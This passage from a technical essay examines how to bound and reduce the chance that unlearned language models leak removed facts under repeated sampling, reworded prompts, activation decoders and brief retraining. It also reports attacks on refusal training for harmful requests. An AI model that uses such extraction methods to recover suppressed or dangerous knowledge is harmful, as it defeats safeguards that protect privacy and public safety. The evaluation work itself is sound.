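Scholten and colleagues calculate this limit with the Clopper–Pearson bound, a statistical method from 1934. The tester draws n answers, counts the number S that leak, and chooses an acceptable risk of error, α. The bound is the value of p at which a test would find S leaks or fewer with a probability of exactly α. In general it is a quantile of the Beta distribution,

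upper bound on p = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

but if nothing leaks, it is simply the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = α:

upper bound on p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If none of 1,024 sampled answers contains the number, the probability p that any one answer contains it could still be as high as 0.29%, at 95% confidence (α = 0.05). At that p, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting the number. Scholten and colleagues used 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 0.45%.

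| Clean answers in the test | Highest p at 95% confidence | Chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3.0% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

These are worst cases. A model that passes may have a much lower p, and a developer may have reasons to think it does, but those reasons must come from something other than the test.

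The same formula gives the number of answers needed for a stronger result. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of a leak, the tester needs about 300 times as many clean answers as the attacker has attempts. For 128 attempts, that is 38,000 answers per question, which is feasible for a few questions. For a million attempts, it is 298 million. At the speed Reisizadeh and colleagues reached with their small model, generating that many answers would take 26 days and scoring them another 78.

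Combining results from many questions lets a tester bound the average p with fewer answers per question, but it doesn't tighten the bound for any single question. If 400 questions produce no leaks in 200 answers each, the tester has 80,000 clean answers, and the average p across the questions is below about 0.004%. But each question had only 200 answers, so the p for any one of them could still be as high as 1.5%. This matters for personal data in Europe, where the likelihood of extraction has to be insignificant for each person.

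Averages over many questions are much more precise than estimates for single questions. When Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated an entire TOFU evaluation 25 times with different random draws, leak@128 averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points.

Separate bounds for many questions also give more chances for error. With 95% confidence on each of 400 questions, up to 20 of the bounds could be wrong on average. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 400 bounds hold can divide α by 400, which raises the bound for a question with 1,024 clean answers from 0.29% to 0.87%.

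### Why graded scores need more samples

The Clopper–Pearson bound requires a yes-or-no judgement of each answer. For scores between 0 and 1, such as word overlap, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It limits the chance that the next answer will score above any chosen level x:

P(score above x) ≤ (share of sampled answers that scored above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

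The second term is a margin for sampling error, and it doesn't depend on how the answers scored. With 1,024 answers, it is 3.8% at 95% confidence and 4.7% at 99%, so the bound can't go below those values even if every answer scored zero. If p were 3.8%, an attacker would have more than a 99% chance of at least one leak in 128 attempts, compared with 31% if p were 0.29%.

The margin is larger because the bound has to hold for every value of x at once. It also shrinks more slowly, since a hundred times as many samples reduce the margin tenfold but reduce the yes-or-no bound for a clean test about a hundredfold. Reducing the margin to 0.29% would take about 176,000 answers. A tester who cares about only one level can avoid this larger margin by choosing that level before the test, counting every answer above it as a leak, and using the Clopper–Pearson bound.

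Scholten and colleagues also propose a quicker score for use during development, the average leakage plus twice its standard deviation. The score carries no guarantee, and it is zero when the test finds no leakage, so it can't be used to detect leaks that the sample missed.

### Calculating the probability of an exact text

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can measure the probability of a rare text without sampling until it appears. The tester supplies the question and the text together, then multiplies the probabilities of the text's tokens. This takes one pass through the model and works as well for a probability of one in a trillion as for one in ten. If the deployed system uses a temperature or a cutoff such as top-p, the tester has to apply the same settings before multiplying.

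Hayes and colleagues used this method to calculate their extraction rates and checked it against sampling. They had a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model continue 250 passages from Wikipedia, each passage 1,000 times. The calculated chances of extracting the passages matched the rates they observed.

Like any test for an exact match, the method suits copied text better than facts. Suppose a model gives the sentence "The new number is 669" with a probability of one in 100,000, and is equally likely to give each of 200 other sentences with the same meaning. The chance that its answer reveals the number is then about one in 500. The probability of one wording is only a lower limit on p, so a high value shows that the model leaks the fact, but the model may still leak it when the value is low.

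*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares this measure with two alternatives. The first is the probability of a revealing keyword once the model has produced the words before it. For the bus, this is the probability of "669" after "The new number is". It is just as quick to calculate and gives higher values, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer, which many services don't allow. The second is the number of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. Jones and colleagues consider this the closest to what a developer wants to know, but it requires the repeated sampling that the other two measures avoid.

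### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

The Beta model predicts the effect of more attempts at the same questions, while Jones and colleagues predict what happens when users send many more distinct prompts than the developer tested. A test may contain a thousand prompts, while users send a popular service billions a day, and a few of those may be far more likely to draw out an unwanted answer than any in the test.

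One method measures, for each test prompt, the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This is called the elicitation probability, and for removed knowledge it equals p. The method then estimates how high p will be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record floods and other rare maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each p into a score:

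score = −log(−log p).

The method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high. If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line, which the method extends to rarer prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst one in a hundred has a p of one in 100 million, and the worst one in a thousand has a p of one in a million. On a base-10 scale, −log p has fallen from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is a p of about one in 2,400. The tester would have had little chance of seeing a leak from any of the original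 thousand prompts, but someone who found the worst of the 100,000 would need only a few thousand draws to get one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base models, using 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 different prompts for each question. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

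A simpler alternative to the Gumbel method fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary prompts determine its prediction for the few extreme ones. It underestimated the worst prompt's p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that leaks.

The Gumbel forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. In larger tests of 1,000 prompts, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on how many prompts the forecast covered. But the line depends on only ten points, so a few unusual test prompts can change its slope considerably.

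These results measure the probability of one exact sentence, so they miss rewordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted keywords in 100 sampled answers per prompt, or 500 for questions where few prompts had produced any hits. The forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its draws. But these samples are too small to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero, so the experiment tested forecasts of common failures from fairly common ones.

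They also forecast the chance of at least one unwanted answer when a service samples one reply to each of n different prompts. With p₁ to pₙ for the individual prompts, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The total probability across many prompts can be high even if p is small for each one, just as it can be over repeated attempts at one prompt. Forecasts of this total from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

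### Importance sampling

Forecasts of this kind need a good estimate of p for each test prompt, in any wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) made such estimates with much less computation by using importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra members of a small group and then give each of those interviews less weight.

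The tester draws answers from a second model that gives the rare answer more often, and weights each one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If x₁ to xₙ are the sampled answers, and h(x) is 1 for an answer that leaks and 0 for any other, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ | original model) / P(xᵢ | second model).

Suppose the original model gives 669 once in 10,000 answers and the second model gives it once in five, always in the same words. Among 500 answers from the second model, about 100 contain 669. Each of these has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, which is 0.0001. If 110 answers happened to contain 669 instead of 100, the estimate would be only 10% too high. A tester who drew 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of never seeing 669.

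Angell and colleagues tested five open models, which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, on 313 such requests. For comparison, they also sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each request, and these alone showed how much a small test can miss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of the 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%.

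In most cases, importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, with the largest reduction in answers needed for the rarest behaviour.

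The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every answer the original can, but a single estimate can still be misleading. Suppose half of the original model's leaks use a wording that the second model produces only once in 10,000 answers. A test of 500 answers will miss that wording 95% of the time and estimate p at half its true value. In the other 5%, one answer with a very large weight will make the estimate about ten times too high. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the second model to keep this variation small, and their choice had the lowest error of those they compared.

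The researchers could check the method only where ordinary sampling still worked. Even there the comparison was imprecise, because an ordinary estimate of one in 1,000 from 10,000 answers has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. They excluded any request for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful. The method sometimes returned much smaller values, including one of about one in 200 billion, and nobody has a direct way to check those.

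The experiments measured refusals and other misbehaviour, not removed facts. A developer could apply the same formula to a fact, but only with access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues note that their own method also requires this access. An outside auditor who can only send questions would have to use ordinary sampling.

### Estimates below one in 100,000

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often a randomly chosen prompt makes one particular token the model's most probable next token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. This differs from repeated sampling because the model always takes its most probable token, so only the prompt is random.

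Some methods search for prompts that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens, they often find none and return an estimate of exactly zero, which is the same mistake as treating a clean test as proof that p is zero. Another method splits the model's internal activations into parts and recombines them as if they were independent. This avoids estimates of zero but tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

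Parulekar and Liu's method divides a very rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a tester could estimate a probability of one in a million by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each with a one in ten chance for samples that passed the one before. The method keeps the samples that pass each step, generates variations on them and measures how many pass the next.

The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than the strongest alternative on two of three small models and almost tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that overestimates could score better. The heavier penalty seems appropriate for a claim of removal, at least if the fact is dangerous or private. A developer who overestimates p may spend more time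 on unlearning than necessary, but one who underestimates it may publish weights that can't be recalled.

Related work also starts with small models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting methods from statistical physics, on the grounds that behaviour too rare to appear in any test will still occur among the enormous number of replies deployed models produce. Angell and colleagues describe its experiments as measuring the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. None of these papers measures a probability of one in a billion for a removed fact in a full-sized model.

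### How errors by the judge add up

All the sampling methods need a judge to decide whether an answer leaks, and the judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated samples as leaks do. Suppose a model never gives the bus number, but an automatic judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its answers. The chance of at least one wrongly flagged answer is 1 − 0.995¹²⁸, or about 47%, in a batch of 128, and over 99% in a batch of 1,000. A tester who counts any flagged answer as a failure would then wrongly conclude that the model leaks.

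The 0.5% false-positive rate is invented, and a good judge may do better. Reisizadeh and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.1% of single answers from RULE, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of them. It might do worse on a model whose wrong answers look more like the right ones.

False alarms matter most when p is small, for the same reason that an imperfect check limits an attacker. With this judge, only about one in six flagged answers is a real leak when p is 0.1%, but almost all are when p is 20%. This may explain why two papers on attacks against refusals seem to disagree. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for false alarms greatly reduced the reported success of several attacks. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts went from the highest success rate to the lowest. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports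 a human check of 400 flagged answers, which suggested that repeated sampling is often less affected by false alarms than a single greedy answer is, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. That works when leaks are frequent, but a fact with a probability of one in 10,000 per answer may leak only once in a long test. In that case, a person can read the flagged answers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a test of 1,024 answers would produce about five false alarms, and anyone who knows that the correct answer is 669 can check them in a minute.

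Missed leaks are harder to correct because they are among the hundreds of answers that nobody reads. If the judge catches only half of the leaks, finding none in 1,024 answers limits p to about 0.58% instead of 0.29%. If it always misses a particular kind of answer, such as one that gives the number in words or describes turning the last digit of 666 upside down, the test places no limit on how often the model gives that answer.

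### Prompts nobody tested

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited samples, a test would measure p only for the prompts it includes. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply to fixed inputs, and that covering every possible input would take too much computation.

The wording of a request can matter more than the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites kept the meaning and weren't designed as attacks, but they often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate rose from about one in 200 billion to one in 670.

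Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 100 requests in the original wording, then did the same with the rewrite that had the highest estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewrite. Rewording may affect removed facts differently from refusals, but a developer who has tested one wording has little reason to assume that p is similar for others.

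Testing many wordings helps but cannot rule out that some leak often. If a tester tries 100 randomly chosen wordings and none leaks often, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the wordings too. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of all wordings from the same source could still leak often. If 3% did, someone who tried another 100 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Angell and colleagues tested whether results carry over to new prompts. They put 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in a test set and used it to predict the worst p among the rest. If F(t) is the share of test prompts with a p no higher than t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

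1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions were reliable, but the researchers seem to have divided the rewrites at random, so many of the "new" prompts would have been rewordings of requests already in the test set. Predictions could be much less accurate for requests on new subjects.

The formula and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues also assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones. This is reasonable for ordinary users, at least for a while, and a developer can build the test from records of past questions or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues warn that attackers may adjust their prompts in response to the model's replies, a case they did not study. An attacker who keeps the wordings that seem to work will reach prompts that random selection would almost never produce.

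Developers can search for such prompts before release. But Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare for any user to encounter, and can miss failures that an attacker would find by searching differently. A failed search therefore does not provide an estimate of p.

A guarantee on the weights, such as (ε, δ)-unlearning, would also cover untested prompts, but Koloskova and colleagues have demonstrated their method only on image classifiers. A developer who reports a very small p for a large language model can therefore support that figure only for particular prompts or a particular source of prompts.

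## Whether training can make the remaining probability small enough

Training can't reduce p to zero, so the aim is to make it small enough for a given number of attempts. Even for 20 attempts, keeping the chance of a leak at 1% requires a p of about one in 2,000, and most unlearning methods leave p far higher. Three newer methods try to change the whole distribution of answers, not just the most probable answer. The first makes answers about the forget set less varied, the second (PMC) trains the model on selected samples of its own answers, and the third (RULE) trains it against leaks found in sampling.

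Reisizadeh and colleagues compared all three on TOFU with temperature and top-p at 1.0. The table's last column gives the share of sampled answers that were correct on questions about authors the model should remember.

| Model | Leaks in 1 attempt | Leaks in 16 attempts | Leaks in 128 attempts | Right answers on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% | 36.9% |
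| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% | 38.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 58.9% | 76.4% | 37.7% |
| PMC | 1.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 39.7% |

By this measure, RULE keeps the average chance of a leak near 1% for about 16 attempts, and PMC for only one.

### Making the answers less varied

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For next-token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

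H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

Suppose a model gives 668 with probability 0.6 and 669, the right bus number, with probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.97 bits. If training reduces it to 0.08 bits by raising the probability of 668 to 0.99, the chance of a leak on each draw falls from 40% to 1%. But if 669 had been the more probable number, the same training would have made a leak almost certain. An entropy penalty therefore helps only if something else has already made a wrong answer the most probable one.

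Scholten and colleagues rely on NPO for that and add two terms to its training objective. One penalises entropy in answers about the forget set, and the other slightly rewards entropy in answers about the retain set, so that the model doesn't become repetitive on every subject. As they strengthened the penalty, the spread of leakage scores on TOFU shrank towards zero. When the reward was strong enough, answers to unrelated questions stayed at least as varied as with plain NPO. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

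The usual answer's word-overlap score also barely changed, from 0.22 with NPO to 0.20, so most of the benefit came from removing the unusually revealing replies.

They also adjust the temperature while the model is running, switching to greedy decoding if the average probability of the most likely token in a reply exceeds a threshold. The entropy penalty makes the model confident about forget-set questions, so the switch mostly affects those. But like a low top-p, this protection is part of the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

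In Reisizadeh and colleagues' comparison, adding the entropy penalty didn't reduce leakage, which was 76.4% after 128 attempts, slightly higher than with NPO alone. However, the training may have been too gentle to test the idea properly. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was a tenth of the one they used for RULE. If the penalty had worked as intended, 128 replies to a question would have been nearly identical, and leakage would hardly have grown after the first reply. Instead, leakage tripled, so the replies must still have varied a lot.

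The favourable results from Scholten and colleagues are also limited, because they come from one small model, Phi-1.5, and a score based on word overlap. It remains unclear how well a stronger penalty would do on leak@k.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also object to the aim, arguing that a model should be able to give varied answers without ever including the forgotten one. Whether the lack of variety matters depends on how the model is used. A model that always answers 668 would still mislead an attacker who takes the most common reply.

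### Training on the model's own answers

When developers repeatedly train a model on its own output, the output tends to become less varied, a problem known as model collapse. To see why, suppose a program gives the number 669 in 5% of its replies. Someone draws 20 replies and resets the program's probabilities to match how often each number appeared. There is a 36% chance that 669 is missing from the batch, which would set its probability to zero permanently. If it does appear, it may still be lost in the next round, and repeating the process eventually leaves only one number.

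In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) cause this collapse deliberately, but only for questions about the forget set. Their method, partial model collapse (PMC), steers the answers, which might otherwise collapse onto 669. For each question, PMC samples several answers, picks the one that shares the fewest words with the model's original answer, and trains the model on it. It also trains on the retain set as usual, then repeats the process with fresh samples.

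Selection of this kind can, in principle, reduce p very quickly. Suppose 80% of a model's answers reveal the bus number, and PMC draws ten at a time. All ten reveal it only 11% of the time, so PMC can choose an answer that doesn't reveal it the other 89% of the time. If the model learned to match the chosen answers exactly, its leak rate would fall from 80% to 11% after one round and to about two in ten billion after the second. Real training is much less exact, and after PMC, models still leaked on 1% of single attempts on TOFU.

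The researchers prove that the process converges on the highest-scoring answers, provided that the model already gives such answers sometimes and that training introduces no errors. They don't claim a guarantee for any real model. With Phi-1.5, for instance, PMC needed at least ten samples per question to reach the best-scoring answers, and with fewer it settled on worse ones.

PMC has a practical advantage for privacy because the developer needs only the questions, whereas NPO and similar methods train repeatedly on the text that someone wants removed. Training on that text can also have side effects. Scholten and colleagues found that NPO lowered the probability of ordinary words from the forget set in unrelated Wikipedia passages by 0.12 on average, while the average change under PMC was about zero.

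NPO could also make a right answer's probability so low that the answer stood out. In a test of 84 TOFU questions converted to multiple choice, with the right answers reworded, an option with an extremely low probability under NPO was often the right one. An attacker could therefore find the answer by choosing the least likely option. PMC showed no such pattern. RULE also directly lowers the probability of right answers, so it could have the same weakness.

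One test of PMC under repeated sampling drew 100 answers to each TOFU question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For nearly every question, even the most revealing answer had no words in common with the true one. The result held when each answer had to start with a fixed phrase, a change that exposed the forgotten facts in a model trained to say "I don't know".

The 14.9% leakage that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured looks much worse, but the tests differ. Scholten and colleagues set top-p to 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, while Reisizadeh and colleagues kept every token. The model sizes and scoring methods also differed. An empty answer has no words in common with the true one, and the Llama model usually collapsed to giving no answer. Other models gave invented facts, gibberish or general refusals.

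The two studies also disagree about the damage to other knowledge. In the TOFU comparison, PMC reduced correct answers about retained authors from 36.9% to 23.5%, the largest loss in the table. Scholten and colleagues found only small losses on a broad test of general knowledge, such as a fall from 60.4% to 59.2% for the Llama model. The two tests cover different kinds of knowledge, and the result may also depend on tuning. Scholten and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each method. They found that performance on other questions dropped sharply when the answers collapsed but soon recovered, so a developer who stopped training during the drop would get a much worse model.

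### Training against the leaks that sampling finds

Most unlearning methods train against a fixed list of answers. If the list contains "The new number is 669", training lowers the probability of that sentence but may leave "Passengers should look for the 669" almost as likely as before. RULE (robust unlearning under leak@k) updates the list with answers the model still generates.

RULE starts from a model that has undergone ordinary unlearning. On TOFU, it draws 20 answers to each forget-set question, and an automatic classifier checks whether each one implies the true answer. RULE adds the leaking answers to the forget set and trains the model against them for five passes through the data. It also draws five answers to each retain-set question and adds the correct ones to the retain set. This may be why the model did slightly better on retained authors than before unlearning. Reisizadeh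 and colleagues ran three rounds. The whole process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

Like testing, training against sampled leaks can miss rare ones. A leak with a probability of one in a thousand has only a 2% chance of appearing among 20 answers and a 6% chance of appearing at least once in the three rounds, so RULE will rarely train against it directly. Its probability may still fall if the training carries over from more common leaks, but checking this would require drawing many more answers.

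The remaining leaks are concentrated in a few questions. If every question leaked on 0.1% of attempts, 12% of them would leak at least once in 128 attempts, but only 4.1% did (about 16 of the 400). A developer could run extra rounds of training on those questions.

The result on TOFU may also be too favourable, because Reisizadeh and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the answers for training and to count the leaks afterwards. If the classifier recognises "669" but misses "six hundred and sixty-nine", RULE would train the model to avoid only the digits, and the final test would not count the words as a leak. The training could even make the words more likely, because the probability taken from the digits moves to other answers.

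For the older methods, a language model acting as a second judge gave results close to the classifier's. This agreement supports using the classifier in general, but RULE's training gives its model far more opportunity to learn answers that the classifier misjudges. PMC had no such advantage, because it selects answers by word overlap rather than with the classifier. The gap between 14.9% and 4.1% may therefore overstate how much better RULE is.

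RULE also used the same 400 questions for training and testing. This is partly reasonable, since those questions cover the facts the developer wants removed. But the test doesn't show what happens when someone rewords a question, which can matter more than drawing extra samples.

The test on the MUSE news articles is harder because the training and test questions differ. GPT-4o wrote the training questions from the articles, and the researchers checked that none of these questions appeared in the test. RULE started from a model unlearned with BLUR-NPO and sampled 50 answers per question in each round. The scores measure word overlap, from 0 to 1.

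| Model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

RULE succeeded almost completely on TOFU but was less successful here. It had the lowest leakage after 128 attempts, but the improvement over BLUR-NPO was modest and came with a further loss of retained knowledge. On a single attempt, it leaked slightly more than the model it started from.

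The new questions may explain much of the difference, but the MUSE model also has 7 billion parameters instead of one billion, and RULE used a different training objective and a lower learning rate. Some of the remaining leakage may also come from guessing or from other knowledge. When asked how many jobs Vodafone planned to cut, a model retrained without the articles also gave the right figure, 11,000, within 128 attempts.

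### What sampling cannot reveal about the weights

An attacker who has the weights could try to read an answer from the model's activations without waiting for the model to state it, by training decoders like those that recovered the year of Paul O'Grady's stag party from unlearned models. In September 2026, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested such decoders on models unlearned with RMU, GradDiff, NPO and three variants of NPO.

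The unlearned models reproduced almost none of the news articles word for word, but the decoders recovered a significant amount of the text. On the WMDP biology questions, models unlearned with three of the methods revealed almost nothing in their written answers, yet the decoders again recovered substantial information. RMU had done well in an earlier test that used simple classifiers to predict the right option from the activations, but decoders that wrote out full answers recovered much more.

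Some of this may be guessing. On TOFU, the decoders' training and test questions probably concern the same 20 authors, so a decoder could learn an author's name from one answer and use it in another. A retrained model would have shown how much a decoder can recover when the knowledge was never there, but the comparison didn't include one.

They also trained the unlearned models for just 75 more steps on a small part of the forget set. On a scale from 0 to 100, NPO's score for reproducing news text rose from 0.3 to 41.5, and the score for SAM, a variant of NPO designed to resist such retraining, rose from 0 to 41.3. The model had scored 56.3 before any unlearning. The retraining text itself may account for part of the increase, but an output score of zero gave little indication of how easily retraining could restore the text.

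PARS, the researchers' own remedy, trains decoders to extract the forgotten material and trains the model to defeat them. After the same retraining, it scored 26.8 on news text, well below the other methods. But it did little to reduce leakage under repeated sampling. On TOFU, PARS leaked on 73.7% of questions within 64 attempts, compared with 75.9% for NPO and 84.3% for the original model. The paper also gives the reduction as 82.7%, which doesn't match these figures. Making knowledge harder to read from the activations seems to be a separate problem from making it less likely to appear in answers.

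The researchers did not probe RULE or PMC, so this work doesn't show whether those methods erase knowledge or only suppress it. If a company keeps the weights private, the difference may not matter much, because its users can only sample answers. If it publishes them, a p of one in a million limits what people can get by asking, but not what they can get by reading the activations or training the model further.

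A small p may even be a useful starting point for an attacker with the weights. LUNAR is an unlearning method that alters one layer to redirect activations about forgotten material towards an "I don't know" reply. In an informal test on invented legal contracts, a model unlearned with LUNAR gave the forgotten answer on about 5% of single attempts, but at least once in 16 attempts for about 30% of questions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the single-attempt rate to 60%. That training used a score calculated from the true answers, which a real attacker would usually lack, but an attacker with another reliable way to check answers could do something similar.

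A certified guarantee would cover any later use of the weights, but Koloskova and colleagues have demonstrated theirs only on image classifiers. For a model whose weights will be public, the main alternative is to keep the material out of the training data.

### Leaving the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. To find that material, they had a language model compile a list of key terms from the WMDP biology documents. They then set aside any training document that contained at least two of the terms.

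The stronger filter discarded all of these documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training stage. For that final stage, the weaker filter passed them to a classifier and kept the ones it judged harmless, so it discarded only 5.0% of the data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by changes made after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues note that people can usually undo existing post-training protections within several hundred steps.

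If knowledge doesn't return when someone tries to restore it, that is much better evidence of removal than a low output probability. But a model trained on filtered data can still use information that a user puts in the prompt or that a search tool supplies. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which disrupts the model's activations on harmful material, helped prevent this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

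The models were also modest by current standards. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version scored 50% on the WMDP biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from the science the filter leaves in.

The headline results rely largely on multiple-choice accuracy, which doesn't measure how often a model would write the answer if asked a thousand times, so they don't show how leakage grows with repeated sampling. TOFU gives some idea of what to expect, because a filtered model is in the same position as one retrained without the forget set. After 128 attempts, the retrained TOFU model had answered far more questions correctly than RULE had.

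Filtering can therefore leave a higher p than RULE even though the model never saw the answer. A developer who wants a bus number never to appear might prefer RULE, while one who wants nothing left to recover would prefer filtering. The model is very unlikely to guess every step of a long technical procedure, so filtering could achieve both goals there, at least if the model can't infer the procedure from related science.

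Skills may be harder to filter out than facts. Hacking, for example, draws heavily on general programming ability, which a developer of a coding model can't remove.

A modest drop in a test score may also make little difference to someone who can try again. Suppose filtering cuts a model's success rate on each hacking task from 90% to 80%. The failure rate doubles, but if the attempts are independent, someone who tries a task twice will still succeed at least once 96% of the time.

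Filtering also has to happen before training. A developer can plan to exclude a known hazard, but a person who asks a company to erase their address usually does so after the model has learned it. The company then has to retrain the model or rely on a method such as PMC or RULE.
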